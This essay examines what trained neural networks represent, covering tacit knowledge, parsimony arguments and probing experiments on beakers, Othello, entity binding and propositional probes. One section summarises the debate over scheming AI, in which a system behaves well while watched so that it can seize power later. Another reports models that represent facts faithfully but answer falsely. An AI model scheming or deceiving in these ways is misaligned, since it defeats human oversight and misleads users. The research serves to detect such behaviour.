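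One theory of this language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings, using one axiom for each. A compositional theory needs only 21 axioms. Ten specify what each name stands for, ten specify what each predicate is true of, and one specifies that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing named. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so no speaker's judgment about a sentence could favour one theory over the other.

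Evans suggested treating the axioms as claims about the states that cause a speaker's judgments. On the list theory, a speaker has 100 such states. On the compositional theory there are 20, one for each word. Two of them contribute to the speaker's reaction to any sentence, and each contributes to the reactions to ten sentences. These claims lead to different expectations:

- Learning: a speaker with reusable states should understand *Fa* after meeting *F* and *a* only in other sentences. Nothing in the list theory leads us to expect this.
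- Loss: a speaker with reusable states who forgets *a* should lose all ten sentences that contain it, and one who forgets both *a* and *F* should lose 19. On the list theory, *Fa* could disappear alone.

Researchers can look for both patterns in a network by withholding combinations during training and later damaging selected parts, which they could not ethically do to a human speaker.

Wright doubts that such evidence would show as much as Evans hoped. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single physical state contributes to every reaction to a sentence containing *a*. This explains the patterns of learning and loss without saying that the state means John. The objection is good, and it applies to networks. Finding a shared cause shows that a network reuses a state, but we need further evidence to show what that state represents.

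He also noticed that Evans assigned 20 states to 21 axioms. No state corresponds to the rule for combining words, because Evans's definition of knowing a word already includes making correct judgments about sentences that contain it. The philosopher Martin Davies discussed the discrepancy in a 1987 paper subtitled "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?" It could matter in a network, because if a separate mechanism combines names with predicates, damaging that mechanism should disrupt all 100 sentences even though every word survives.

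Even a reusable state need not be a belief. Evans compared a rat that avoids a food after being made ill by it with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat only avoids the food, while the person might avoid it, keep it from the children, feed it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and want. Knowledge of an axiom, which philosophers call tacit, is more like the rat's disposition because it is used only to interpret sentences.

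### How the preference depends on size

The compositional theory looks far more economical because the example has ten words of each kind. With *n* names and *n* predicates, the list needs *n*² axioms and the compositional theory needs 2*n* + 1.

| Names and predicates (*n* of each) | List | Compositional theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 21 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 201 |

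With two of each, the list is shorter. The compositional theory is shorter from three onwards, and its advantage grows quickly. But this count treats all axioms as equally long, and a rule for combining words may be much harder to state, or to build, than a single entry in a list. If the rule counted as ten entries, the list would still be shorter at *n* = 4 (16 against 18), and the compositional theory would first be shorter at *n* = 5 (20 against 25). A toy network trained on a few sentences may therefore be a poor guide to a model trained on billions.

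### Davies on common causes

Davies developed Evans's idea into an account of tacit knowledge that researchers can apply to networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains it with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". If one component of the network contributes to the answer for every prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, Davies calls the process causally systematic with respect to that pattern. If the network has memorised each prompt with its answer, it has no such component. An intervention can distinguish the two cases, because altering a common component changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower prompts, whereas altering one memorised link changes a single answer.

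Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could meet his conditions. He required inputs with related meanings to share a property that makes the network process them alike, but the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If no exact pattern recurs, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle both. His conditions would then group a distributed network with one that has memorised everything, which seems wrong if the two generalise differently.

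Budding weakens the requirement. In a language model, words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and she argues that this similarity is enough to engage a shared mechanism. She finds preliminary support in experiments that edit single facts, though she acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow the same path. She says neural networks lack explicit knowledge because their weights don't form a readable database of rules, but this leaves open whether their activation vectors are explicit.

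### One variable instead of nine links

Animal psychologists have used a similar argument from economy in favour of hidden states. In 1959, Neal Miller considered three things that make a rat drink: going without water, eating dry food and being injected with salt solution. He also considered three effects: how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water and how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water. Connecting every cause directly to every effect takes 3 × 3 = 9 links. If all the causes act on a single variable, thirst, which produces all the effects, only 3 + 3 = 6 links are needed. In the 1990s, Andrew Whiten applied the same reasoning to chimpanzees, which might treat many different cues as signs that another animal knows or wants something.

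With two causes and two effects, both diagrams have four links, so this preference depends on size too. Counting links is also a weak reason for believing in thirst. Elliott Sober, in *Black Box Inference* (1998), proposed deciding such cases by an empirical test. The two diagrams predict different things, as some simple algebra shows. Let *b*ᵢⱼ be the strength of the direct link from cause *i* to effect *j*. If everything passes through one variable and the influences are proportional, then

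*b*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ × *c*ⱼ,

where *a*ᵢ is the influence of cause *i* on thirst and *c*ⱼ the influence of thirst on effect *j*. If a day without water increases drinking twice as much as dry food does, it must also increase lever-pressing twice as much. Nine independent links could have any strengths. The single variable also makes a prediction about cases in which the causes stay the same. If thirst varies a little by itself, drinking and lever-pressing should still rise and fall together.

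Such predictions can turn out wrong. In 1950, Miller and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats when food was freely available but worked less for food when they had to earn it. A single variable called hunger could not explain both effects, so the more economical diagram was wrong for these animals.

We could run the same kind of test on a network by altering the state that represents the spy helping the poet. If all the answers depend on that state, they should change together, whether the text was in the active or the passive voice. But the state could still be an atomic code, with no parts. Miller's argument supports only a distinct state that many later steps use. Showing that the state has parts requires evidence like Evans's patterns of learning and loss.

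### Which kind of simplicity?

People who appeal to parsimony in this debate often mean different things by it, and their standards can favour opposite theories of the same network. Those who object to inner sentences usually want fewer kinds of entity, and a theory that mentions only units, weights and activations has fewer than one that adds propositions. Evans compares length of description. Adding kinds of entity can shorten a description, since 21 axioms about words and a rule for combining them replace 100 about sentences.

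Statisticians care about the number of adjustable parameters, because a model with many of them can fit accidents in the data and then predict badly. In the 1970s, Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data by

log-likelihood − number of parameters,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data already collected. Miller's nine links are nine parameters. His six are effectively five, because doubling every *a*ᵢ and halving every *c*ⱼ changes nothing. The nine-link model must therefore improve the log-likelihood by more than four to be worth its extra parameters. This gives parsimony a clear justification, but one that concerns prediction from limited data. An engineer who has the weights does not need to estimate *f*. Parameter counts still matter when researchers fit an interpretation to a sample of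 activations and hope that it will hold for the rest.

None of this shows that training tends to produce what a theorist would prefer, but there is some evidence about training. For *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) gave small networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed. A few simple functions turned up again and again. The networks took seven yes-or-no inputs, which can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there were 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, even billions of random networks would almost certainly never compute the same function twice. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) reported that networks set up to have a weaker bias towards simple functions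 generalised less well on simple tasks.

However, many mechanisms can produce the same function, which is just a pattern of inputs and outputs. In *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue that among one-to-one codes for combinations of attributes, the compositional ones have the shortest descriptions, and that training by gradient descent, the usual method of small corrections, tends to favour them. This is the best reason so far for thinking that training might build reusable parts that nobody specified, but it does not show that those parts would include a subject, a verb and an object.

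What is simple for a network can also differ from what is simple for us. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised the answers it had seen. After much more training, it found a general method and answered the other sums correctly too. The method treated numbers as angles and combined their sines and cosines. A penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions, had led the network to replace memorised answers with a rule that few people would have written down.

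Simplicity bias can keep a network from learning content that a theorist would expect to find. Shah, Tamuly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Either half was enough to classify the image. The networks relied on the digit alone, and their accuracy fell to chance when the digits no longer predicted the label. A network that can classify its training examples from a simple cue may never form the proposition behind the labels.

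### Beliefs that no one stored

In a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Daniel Dennett gave the standard example of an attitude without an inner sentence. A programmer says that a rival chess program "wants" to get its queen out early. This description may be true and help an opponent plan, even if the program contains no instruction like "Get the queen out early". The tendency comes from many rules about other matters, working together.

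Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and assuming it will act reasonably on those beliefs and wants. This often works for chess programs, animals and people when nobody knows the details of the machinery. Dennett holds that a system we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs, whether or not it contains a sentence for each one.

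The endless trivial beliefs that no finite system could store separately also count in Dennett's favour. Almost everyone believes that no teapot is larger than Belgium, or than France, and so on, though most people have never considered the matter.

Lewis Carroll showed in an 1895 dialogue why some rules have to be hardwired. Suppose a system contains the sentences "The spy helped the poet" and "If the spy helped the poet, the spy gets a medal". To infer that the spy gets a medal, it must apply a rule. If it must first store that rule as another sentence ("If those two sentences are true, so is the conclusion"), it needs a further rule to apply the new sentence, and so on forever.

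Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory required less than his critics supposed. The rules of thought can be built into the machinery, but a thought that helps cause other thoughts must be explicit. The belief about teapots need not exist as a sentence until someone thinks it. The chess program may have no sentence about its queen, but it explicitly represents the board and the moves it considers. This reply answers the objections about infinite beliefs and the regress. Dennett's example still shows that successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing a desire to it is no evidence that the system explicitly represents that desire.

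### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows how little a system's behaviour can reveal about the mechanism that produces it. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. It could seem intelligent for the full hour, but the programmers did all the thinking in its replies, and Block judged the machine itself to be as intelligent as a toaster.

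Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion were sensible, 10⁵¹ would remain, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. No real network could store a table of that size, so a model that converses well about arbitrary subjects must be using regularities in language. It could still have memorised common exchanges, and the regularities it uses need not involve whole propositions.

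Block's table also shows that parsimony alone gives little guidance. Its mechanism contains almost nothing except strings and a search procedure, so it is very simple if simplicity means few kinds of entity, but its description would be longer than any library. Dennett's chess program shows that we can't infer an inner sentence from every successful prediction, and Block's table shows that good behaviour doesn't even establish that a system thinks.

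### Thought logging

Chalmers nevertheless thinks attitudes will be central to explaining AI systems, as they are to explaining people. He places his project in the 1970s tradition of radical interpretation. David Lewis imagined someone who knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and must work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has only behaviour to go on. Block's table would be a serious problem for Davidson's interpreter, who could not tell it from a person typing. Lewis's interpreter knows how the machine works and can take that into account, as can a researcher with access to a network's activations.

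Chalmers's central task is thought logging, which means building a system that records an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. For the example passage, the log might record that the model judges that the spy helped the poet, then judges that the spy gets a medal, and then intends to answer "the palace". Since a system may have infinitely many dispositional beliefs, he suggests limiting the log to active judgments, to the most significant attitudes or to those that match a query. The entries would be sentences even if the states they record were not. For example, a map-like state could give rise to the entry "The palace is north of the river" without containing a subject or a predicate.

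The drawback of this freedom is that one entry in a log of dispositional beliefs can cover two different mechanisms. Suppose two networks both answer "yes" when asked whether the sentence "The capital of France is Paris or Lyon" is true. One has memorised the answer to that whole question. The other retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital and applies a general procedure for "or". If an engineer changed the stored capital to Marseille, the second network would start answering "no", while the first would go on answering "yes". The log would have the same entry for both networks, so the engineer could not use it to predict this difference.

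A log of active judgments would do better here, since it should include the second network's judgment that Paris is the capital before it answers. Recording how much computation the network needs to turn a stored belief into an active judgment would also separate facts it can look up from facts it must derive. Both repairs put information about the mechanism back into the log, which seems right. This suggests that attitudes are useful summaries of what a network does, but not a substitute for finding out how it does it.

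### The dispute over explicit goals

The argument against positing inner states has returned in a dispute about whether AI systems might secretly pursue their own goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examined the possibility that a system behaves well in training only to gain power later. One argument he discussed is that many different goals would give a clever system a reason to behave well while its trainers are watching, and the trainers intended only a few of them, so training seems likely to produce a goal they did not intend.

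Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks often succeed. We therefore cannot infer how likely training is to reach one kind of function from how many functions of that kind there are.

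They also object to what they call goal realism, the view that a system's goal is an inner fact beyond its patterns of behaviour, as though training wrote a goal into a slot that a general planner then reads. They prefer goal reductionism, on which talk of goals summarises behaviour and the lower-level processes that produce it. They argue that a goal slot would be inefficient, because a network that does one kind of work can have its aims built into many specialised responses, as Dennett's chess program does with its aim of getting its queen out early, and then it needs no general planner.

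Their point about counting is sound and doesn't depend on reductionism. Their argument about efficiency depends on circumstances, much as Evans's example depends on the number of words. A system that always serves the same aim has little use for a slot to store it. But a language model that receives new instructions in every conversation has to keep track of what it has been asked to do, and a reusable way of representing tasks could be more efficient than separate machinery for each. Such a representation would be an explicit goal in a modest sense, but it would come from the user and last only as long as the conversation, so it would not be evidence of a lasting secret goal.

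Reductionism is also less helpful when two systems have behaved identically so far. One may keep behaving well in situations that its trainers never tested while the other does not, and only a difference in mechanism or input could explain this. A summary of past behaviour would not capture that difference, even though it need not be a difference between two stored sentences.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied to Belrose and Pope that the counting argument he defends weights algorithms by their simplicity, rather than just counting goals or functions. The dispute then depends on whether an algorithm with a hidden goal is simpler than one without, by whatever measure of simplicity training favours. Nobody has yet measured that for a large model.

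## Reading facts about a described world from a network's activations

To check what a trained network contains, researchers usually start with a text that describes a small world whose facts they already know, such as a few beakers or a board game. They then test whether a probe can recover those facts from the network's activation vectors alone.

### Training a probe on one fact

Suppose a story begins "The third beaker has 4 blue" and continues "Drain 2 from the third beaker." The third beaker now has two units of blue liquid, although no sentence states this. To find out whether a model's vectors carry this fact, an investigator collects a few thousand such stories and labels each one "yes" or "no" for whether the third beaker ends up with two units of blue. The model processes every story with its weights fixed, and the investigator saves the activation vector *x* from one layer at the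 same position in each story, such as the word "blue" in the opening description. A simple classifier, called a probe, then predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. The investigator fits the weights in that sum on most of the stories and tests the probe on the rest.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If the answer is "yes" in one story out of ten, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time. If most instructions leave the third beaker alone, a probe can do well by reporting the beaker's initial contents. Researchers therefore compare the probe with simple guesses like these. They also compare it with the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights, because even such a network preserves much of the information in its input.

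### Story worlds

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran this kind of test on the language models BART and T5 after training them further on the stories. In both models, the part that reads the text lets each word's vector depend on later words as well as earlier ones, so the vectors for a beaker's opening description can reflect the instructions that follow. The probe averaged those vectors and applied a linear transformation. It then compared the result with the model's own vectors for candidate sentences, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue", and chose the best match. For a second set of stories, taken from a text adventure game, the probe classified propositions, such as that a chest is open or that a key is in it, as true, false or unknown.

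| | Beakers: single beaker right | Beakers: whole state right | Game: single entity or pair right | Game: whole state right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common outcome | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The beaker result is weaker than its 75.5% accuracy suggests. Guessing "no change" is correct for 62.7% of the beakers, so the other 37.3% changed. Even if the probe was correct for every unchanged beaker, the remaining 12.8 points must come from changed ones, so we can be sure only that it was correct for at least a third of those. The game result is more impressive, although the probe recovered the whole state in only about half of the cases.

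They also edited the vectors. They took two stories with the same opening, one in which the first beaker was then emptied and one in which the second was. They then replaced the second beaker's vectors in the first story with those from the second story. The combined vectors did not come from any single text, but they should represent both beakers as empty. In 75.4% of cases, T5 continued with an instruction that made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited stories. The vectors therefore affected what T5 wrote, and the investigators could combine representations of two beakers from different stories.

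The location of the facts depended on the stories. With the beakers, a probe that read the wrong beaker's description did little better than guessing the most common outcome. In the game, a probe that read facts about one object from the mentions of another recovered 50.4% of whole states, compared with 53.8% when it used that object's own mentions. A probe can therefore read a fact about the chest at the word "key", which makes it hard to say which vector represents the fact.

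Later work questioned how much models rely on such information. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models' predictions instead of using probes. Its less favourable results suggested that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories about objects moving between boxes and found no consistent record of all the boxes in the final token's vectors in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It also warns that scores on such tasks can make a probe look better than it is. With seven boxes of three objects each, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right about 18 of the 21 objects for any given box, or 86%.

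A model may still have information about all the boxes even if its activations at the last word don't contain a complete record of them. Attention can retrieve information from earlier positions when a question requires it, so a transformer doesn't have to combine the whole situation into one vector. It may represent many separate facts without ever representing their conjunction.

### The Othello board

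A board game allows a cleaner test, because the moves determine what is on every square. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Four discs start in the centre, so a game is a sequence of up to 60 moves, each recorded as the square where the disc was placed.

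Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random games. It received only the names of the moves, and never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model could not have memorised the games it was tested on.

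They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% they misclassified on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, but on the random network they were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted the vectors in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors instead of 2.59), so the network was not just recalling positions from training.

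Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it does not, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when

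*m* × *t* = 1,

and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can separate the black discs from the white ones. When Nanda and colleagues asked linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also edit a square by adding a single vector, which left 0.10 errors on average when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

This makes the original result easier to interpret. The network did keep track of the board, but it did not represent colour in any directly readable form. The extra layer in the first team's probes had probably worked out the colour by combining *m* and *t*.

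### One board or many local rules?

A network could predict legal moves without a unified representation of the board if it had learned many rules that each cover a small part of the game. These rules could work in two ways, which have different implications.

Some local rules would depend on the state of the squares. For example, a player may move to D3 if D3 is empty, D4 holds an opponent's disc and D5 holds one of the player's own. A complete player needs 960 rules of this form, one for each possible combination of empty square, direction and number of trapped discs on an Othello board. A network that used all 960 would have no general concept of a legal move, but it would still represent the state of the squares explicitly, since the rules depend on it. Other local rules might make predictions directly from patterns in the sequence of moves, without using the state of the board. In that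 case, the board state that a probe recovers could be a by-product.

The editing experiments are strong evidence that the network does not rely only on shortcuts of the second kind, because changes to the square vectors alter the moves as the rules of Othello require. But Nanda and colleagues found signs that it uses some shortcuts. From about move 30, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. The comparison uses a somewhat strict standard for the board, which counts as computed only when all 64 squares are right. If each square were right 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole board would be right only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of the time. But the researchers saw similar trends with other criteria, and editing squares still changed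 the moves in late positions, so the network seems to use the board together with simpler methods.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but this similarity does not show that the models use it to compute their moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for single neurons that follow rules of the game, yet describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to choose moves. A network can therefore have both local rules and a board representation, and it is still unclear how much its choice of moves depends on the board.

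Philosophers have mostly accepted that the network represents the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding that someone calling out Othello moves has two kinds of seeds beside them, arranged in a grid that matches the game. The caller might never consult the seeds, and the way to find out is to move one and see whether the next call changes. Editing the network's activations is the equivalent test. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the network as having learned an internal model of the game.

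A network with an error rate of 0.01% in random games could still fail systematically on the hardest positions, because random play rarely produces them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial sequences chosen to expose such failures. A network that represents the board only approximately, or that has learned a large but incomplete set of local rules, should fail more often on these sequences than on random games.

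### How a model keeps two pairs apart

Each square of an Othello board has a fixed identity, so a model does not have to match each state to its square. But if an ordinary text says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, the model has to use the text to bind Alice to France and Bob to Thailand, since another text could swap the countries.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model attaches matching labels to the two members of each pair. The vectors at the four important words are then approximately

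Alice: *alice* + *e*₀    France: *france* + *a*₀

Bob: *bob* + *e*₁    Thailand: *thailand* + *a*₁

where *e*₀ and *a*₀ are the labels for the first pair, and *e*₁ and *a*₁ those for the second. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's and finds Thailand, so it answers "Bangkok".

To test this, they estimated the difference *a*₁ − *a*₀ by averaging over many texts with different names and countries, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the France vector and subtracting it from the Thailand vector should swap the labels without changing the countries. In LLaMA-30b, accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for questions about the second, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the labels on the names had almost the same effect.

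The most informative test exchanged both sets of labels. If each exchange had simply damaged the vectors, two should have lowered accuracy more than one. Instead, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%, as expected if only the match between the labels matters and the second exchange therefore undoes the first. Using random vectors in place of the labels left accuracy at 97% or higher.

Other edits showed that the parts could be replaced separately. When the researchers replaced one country's vector with a country vector from another text, the model gave the new country's capital for the person who had been paired with the old country, and still answered correctly about the other person. Swapping the two names' positions while keeping their labels made almost no difference. Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model the researchers tested used such labels, and labels from one task worked in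 others. But models solved one question-answering task by a different method.

These labels may record the order in which things appear. In the blog post *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, jackransome says that later work has shown binding labels to be ordering labels, citing a 2025 study by Prakash and colleagues, who traced the flow of information inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct. This is consistent with the experiment on positions, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the names after the model had labelled them, so the labels could have meant "first" and "second" from the start.

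If these representations encode only the order in which people are mentioned, they are less like grammatical roles than they appear. "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet was helped by the spy" describe the same event but mention the two people in opposite orders. To work out who did the helping, a model would also need other information, such as whether the sentence is active or passive.

### From labels to propositions

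If models use matching labels, a probe can use them too. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a probe that reads activations and returns statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). They ran it on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The probe works in two steps.

First, four linear probes search the vectors at every word for names, countries, occupations and foods respectively. A probe has a direction for each word it can recognise, which is the average vector for that word minus the average for the whole category. The probe outputs the word whose direction fits best, or nothing if none fits well enough.

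The second step matches each country, occupation and food to a name. To find out how the model compares labels, the researchers first moved the labels of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which name went with which country. They then shifted the name vectors in one direction and the country vectors in another, and measured whether the probability of the right answer rose. Combining many such measurements gave them a matrix *H* for which

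*e*ᵢᵀ *H* *a*ⱼ

should be large only when *i* = *j*, that is, when the labels belong to the same pair. Of the model's 5,120 dimensions, 50 were enough to carry the labels. The probe compares each country with each name within those dimensions and chooses the name with the best match.

Each passage described where two people lived, what they did for a living and what they liked to eat, six propositions in all. The researchers trained the probe only on simple template sentences, then tested it on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact. The table shows how often each method recovered exactly the right six propositions, and the average overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the recovered and correct sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

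| Passages | Exact set: probe | Exact set: model's answers | Overlap: probe | Overlap: model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

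One wrong proposition out of six reduces the overlap to 5/7, or about 0.71, so a score of 0.90 on the stories means that the probe usually made at most one mistake. Much of what the probe does, such as finding the country at the word "Italy", is close to reading the text. The more important part is binding, which means matching each word to the right person. When the researchers replaced the 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the overlap on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. A probe that recognised every word but matched half of them to the wrong person would also score 0.33, since three right propositions and three wrong ones give an overlap of 3/9.

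The vectors also grouped by person in sentences such as "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so the probe does not just link words that are in the same sentence. With three people, however, the match did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though editing the same 50 dimensions could swap their countries.

In the last two rows of the table, the probe and the model's answers disagree. The instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers far less accurate but left the decoded facts intact. The same was largely true when Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages. Another test used passages that stated the sex of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The decoded facts showed gender bias, but less than the answers did. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully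 but report it unfaithfully.

This result is the most useful one for checking a model's answers against its internal states. It is less surprising in the first case than it may seem, because a model that is supposed to answer the opposite has to keep track of the right answer in order to avoid it. A record of what the text says also differs from a belief that the text is true, and researchers study such beliefs with a different kind of probe.

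### How much of the work does the probe do?

A probe can predict a property from a network's activations even if the network does not represent that property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, by Hewitt and Liang (2019), argues that a probe's results depend on both the vectors it is given and its own ability to learn. For example, a probe that labels "walk" as a verb may be reading a grammatical category from the vector, or it may have recognised the word and learned during its own training that "walk" is a verb.

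A control task shows how well a probe can do by memorising. The investigator gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes with an extra layer, and were more selective. The larger probes were more accurate on more complex grammatical relations, so a simple probe can miss information that is present in the activations.

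*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. One of its probes scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little to its performance. The objection seems right, because any vector that identifies the word "walk" contains everything needed to look up an arbitrary label for it. Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between the two scores, therefore leaves it unclear whether the probe or the network explains the success. High selectivity rules out memorising words, but the probe may still rely on some other cue.

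The control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a vector from a chain of reasoning will help a model solve a task. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

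Voita and Titov proposed measuring effort as well as accuracy in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability *p*, sending that label costs

−log₂ *p* bits,

which is one bit for a coin toss and close to zero for a confident correct prediction. In the version known as online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If the vectors make the fact easy to read, the probe learns quickly and most of the labels cost almost nothing.

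Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two networks on which the probe ends up equally accurate. The first 100 labels take 100 bits for each network. On network A, the probe then gives the right label a probability of 0.98 each time, so the other 900 labels take about 26 bits, for a total of 126. On network B, the probe gives the right label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 labels, which take about 295 bits, and reaches 0.98 for the last 500, which take about 15. The total is 410 bits. An ordinary accuracy test at the end would score the networks equally, even though the probe needed many more labels to reach that accuracy on B. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes online coding alongside another way of calculating the length, which adds a direct penalty for the complexity of the probe.

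Measured like this, explicitness is a matter of degree. This fits Kirsh's view that explicit information is quick to read, and adds a unit for measuring it. However, the code length depends on the type of probe. The colour of an Othello disc would need a long code with a linear probe and a much shorter one with a probe that can multiply *m* by *t*. The next layer of the network also begins by computing weighted sums of the vector, so a short code with a linear probe is the best available sign that the network could use the information. It does not show that the information has parts, because an atomic representation of a whole sentence could have an equally short code.

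### Squares, pairs and sentences

Decoding by itself tests only the first of the four requirements for a sentence-like representation, that the fact can be recovered from the vectors. Experiments with new combinations of familiar parts partly test the second, binding. To show that later steps use the state, researchers had to edit the vectors, as they did with the beakers, the board and the binding labels. None of these experiments shows whether the network marks a proposition as asserted, supposed or doubted.

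The representation of an Othello square passes the tests of recovery and use, but it has little of the structure of a sentence. In English, "E6 is mine" has a subject and a predicate, but the probe learned a separate direction for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. It could succeed even if "E6 is mine" and "D5 is mine" shared no part that means "mine". The two could be as separate as the *spy-as-helper* and *spy-as-helped* units that Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about. To find a shared part, one could train a probe on some of the squares and see whether it can predict the directions for the rest. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that their probes' directions for the squares form a rough grid, in which neighbouring squares tend to be near each other. This suggests a map, and Chalmers counts map-like states as true or false without requiring them to be built like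 sentences.

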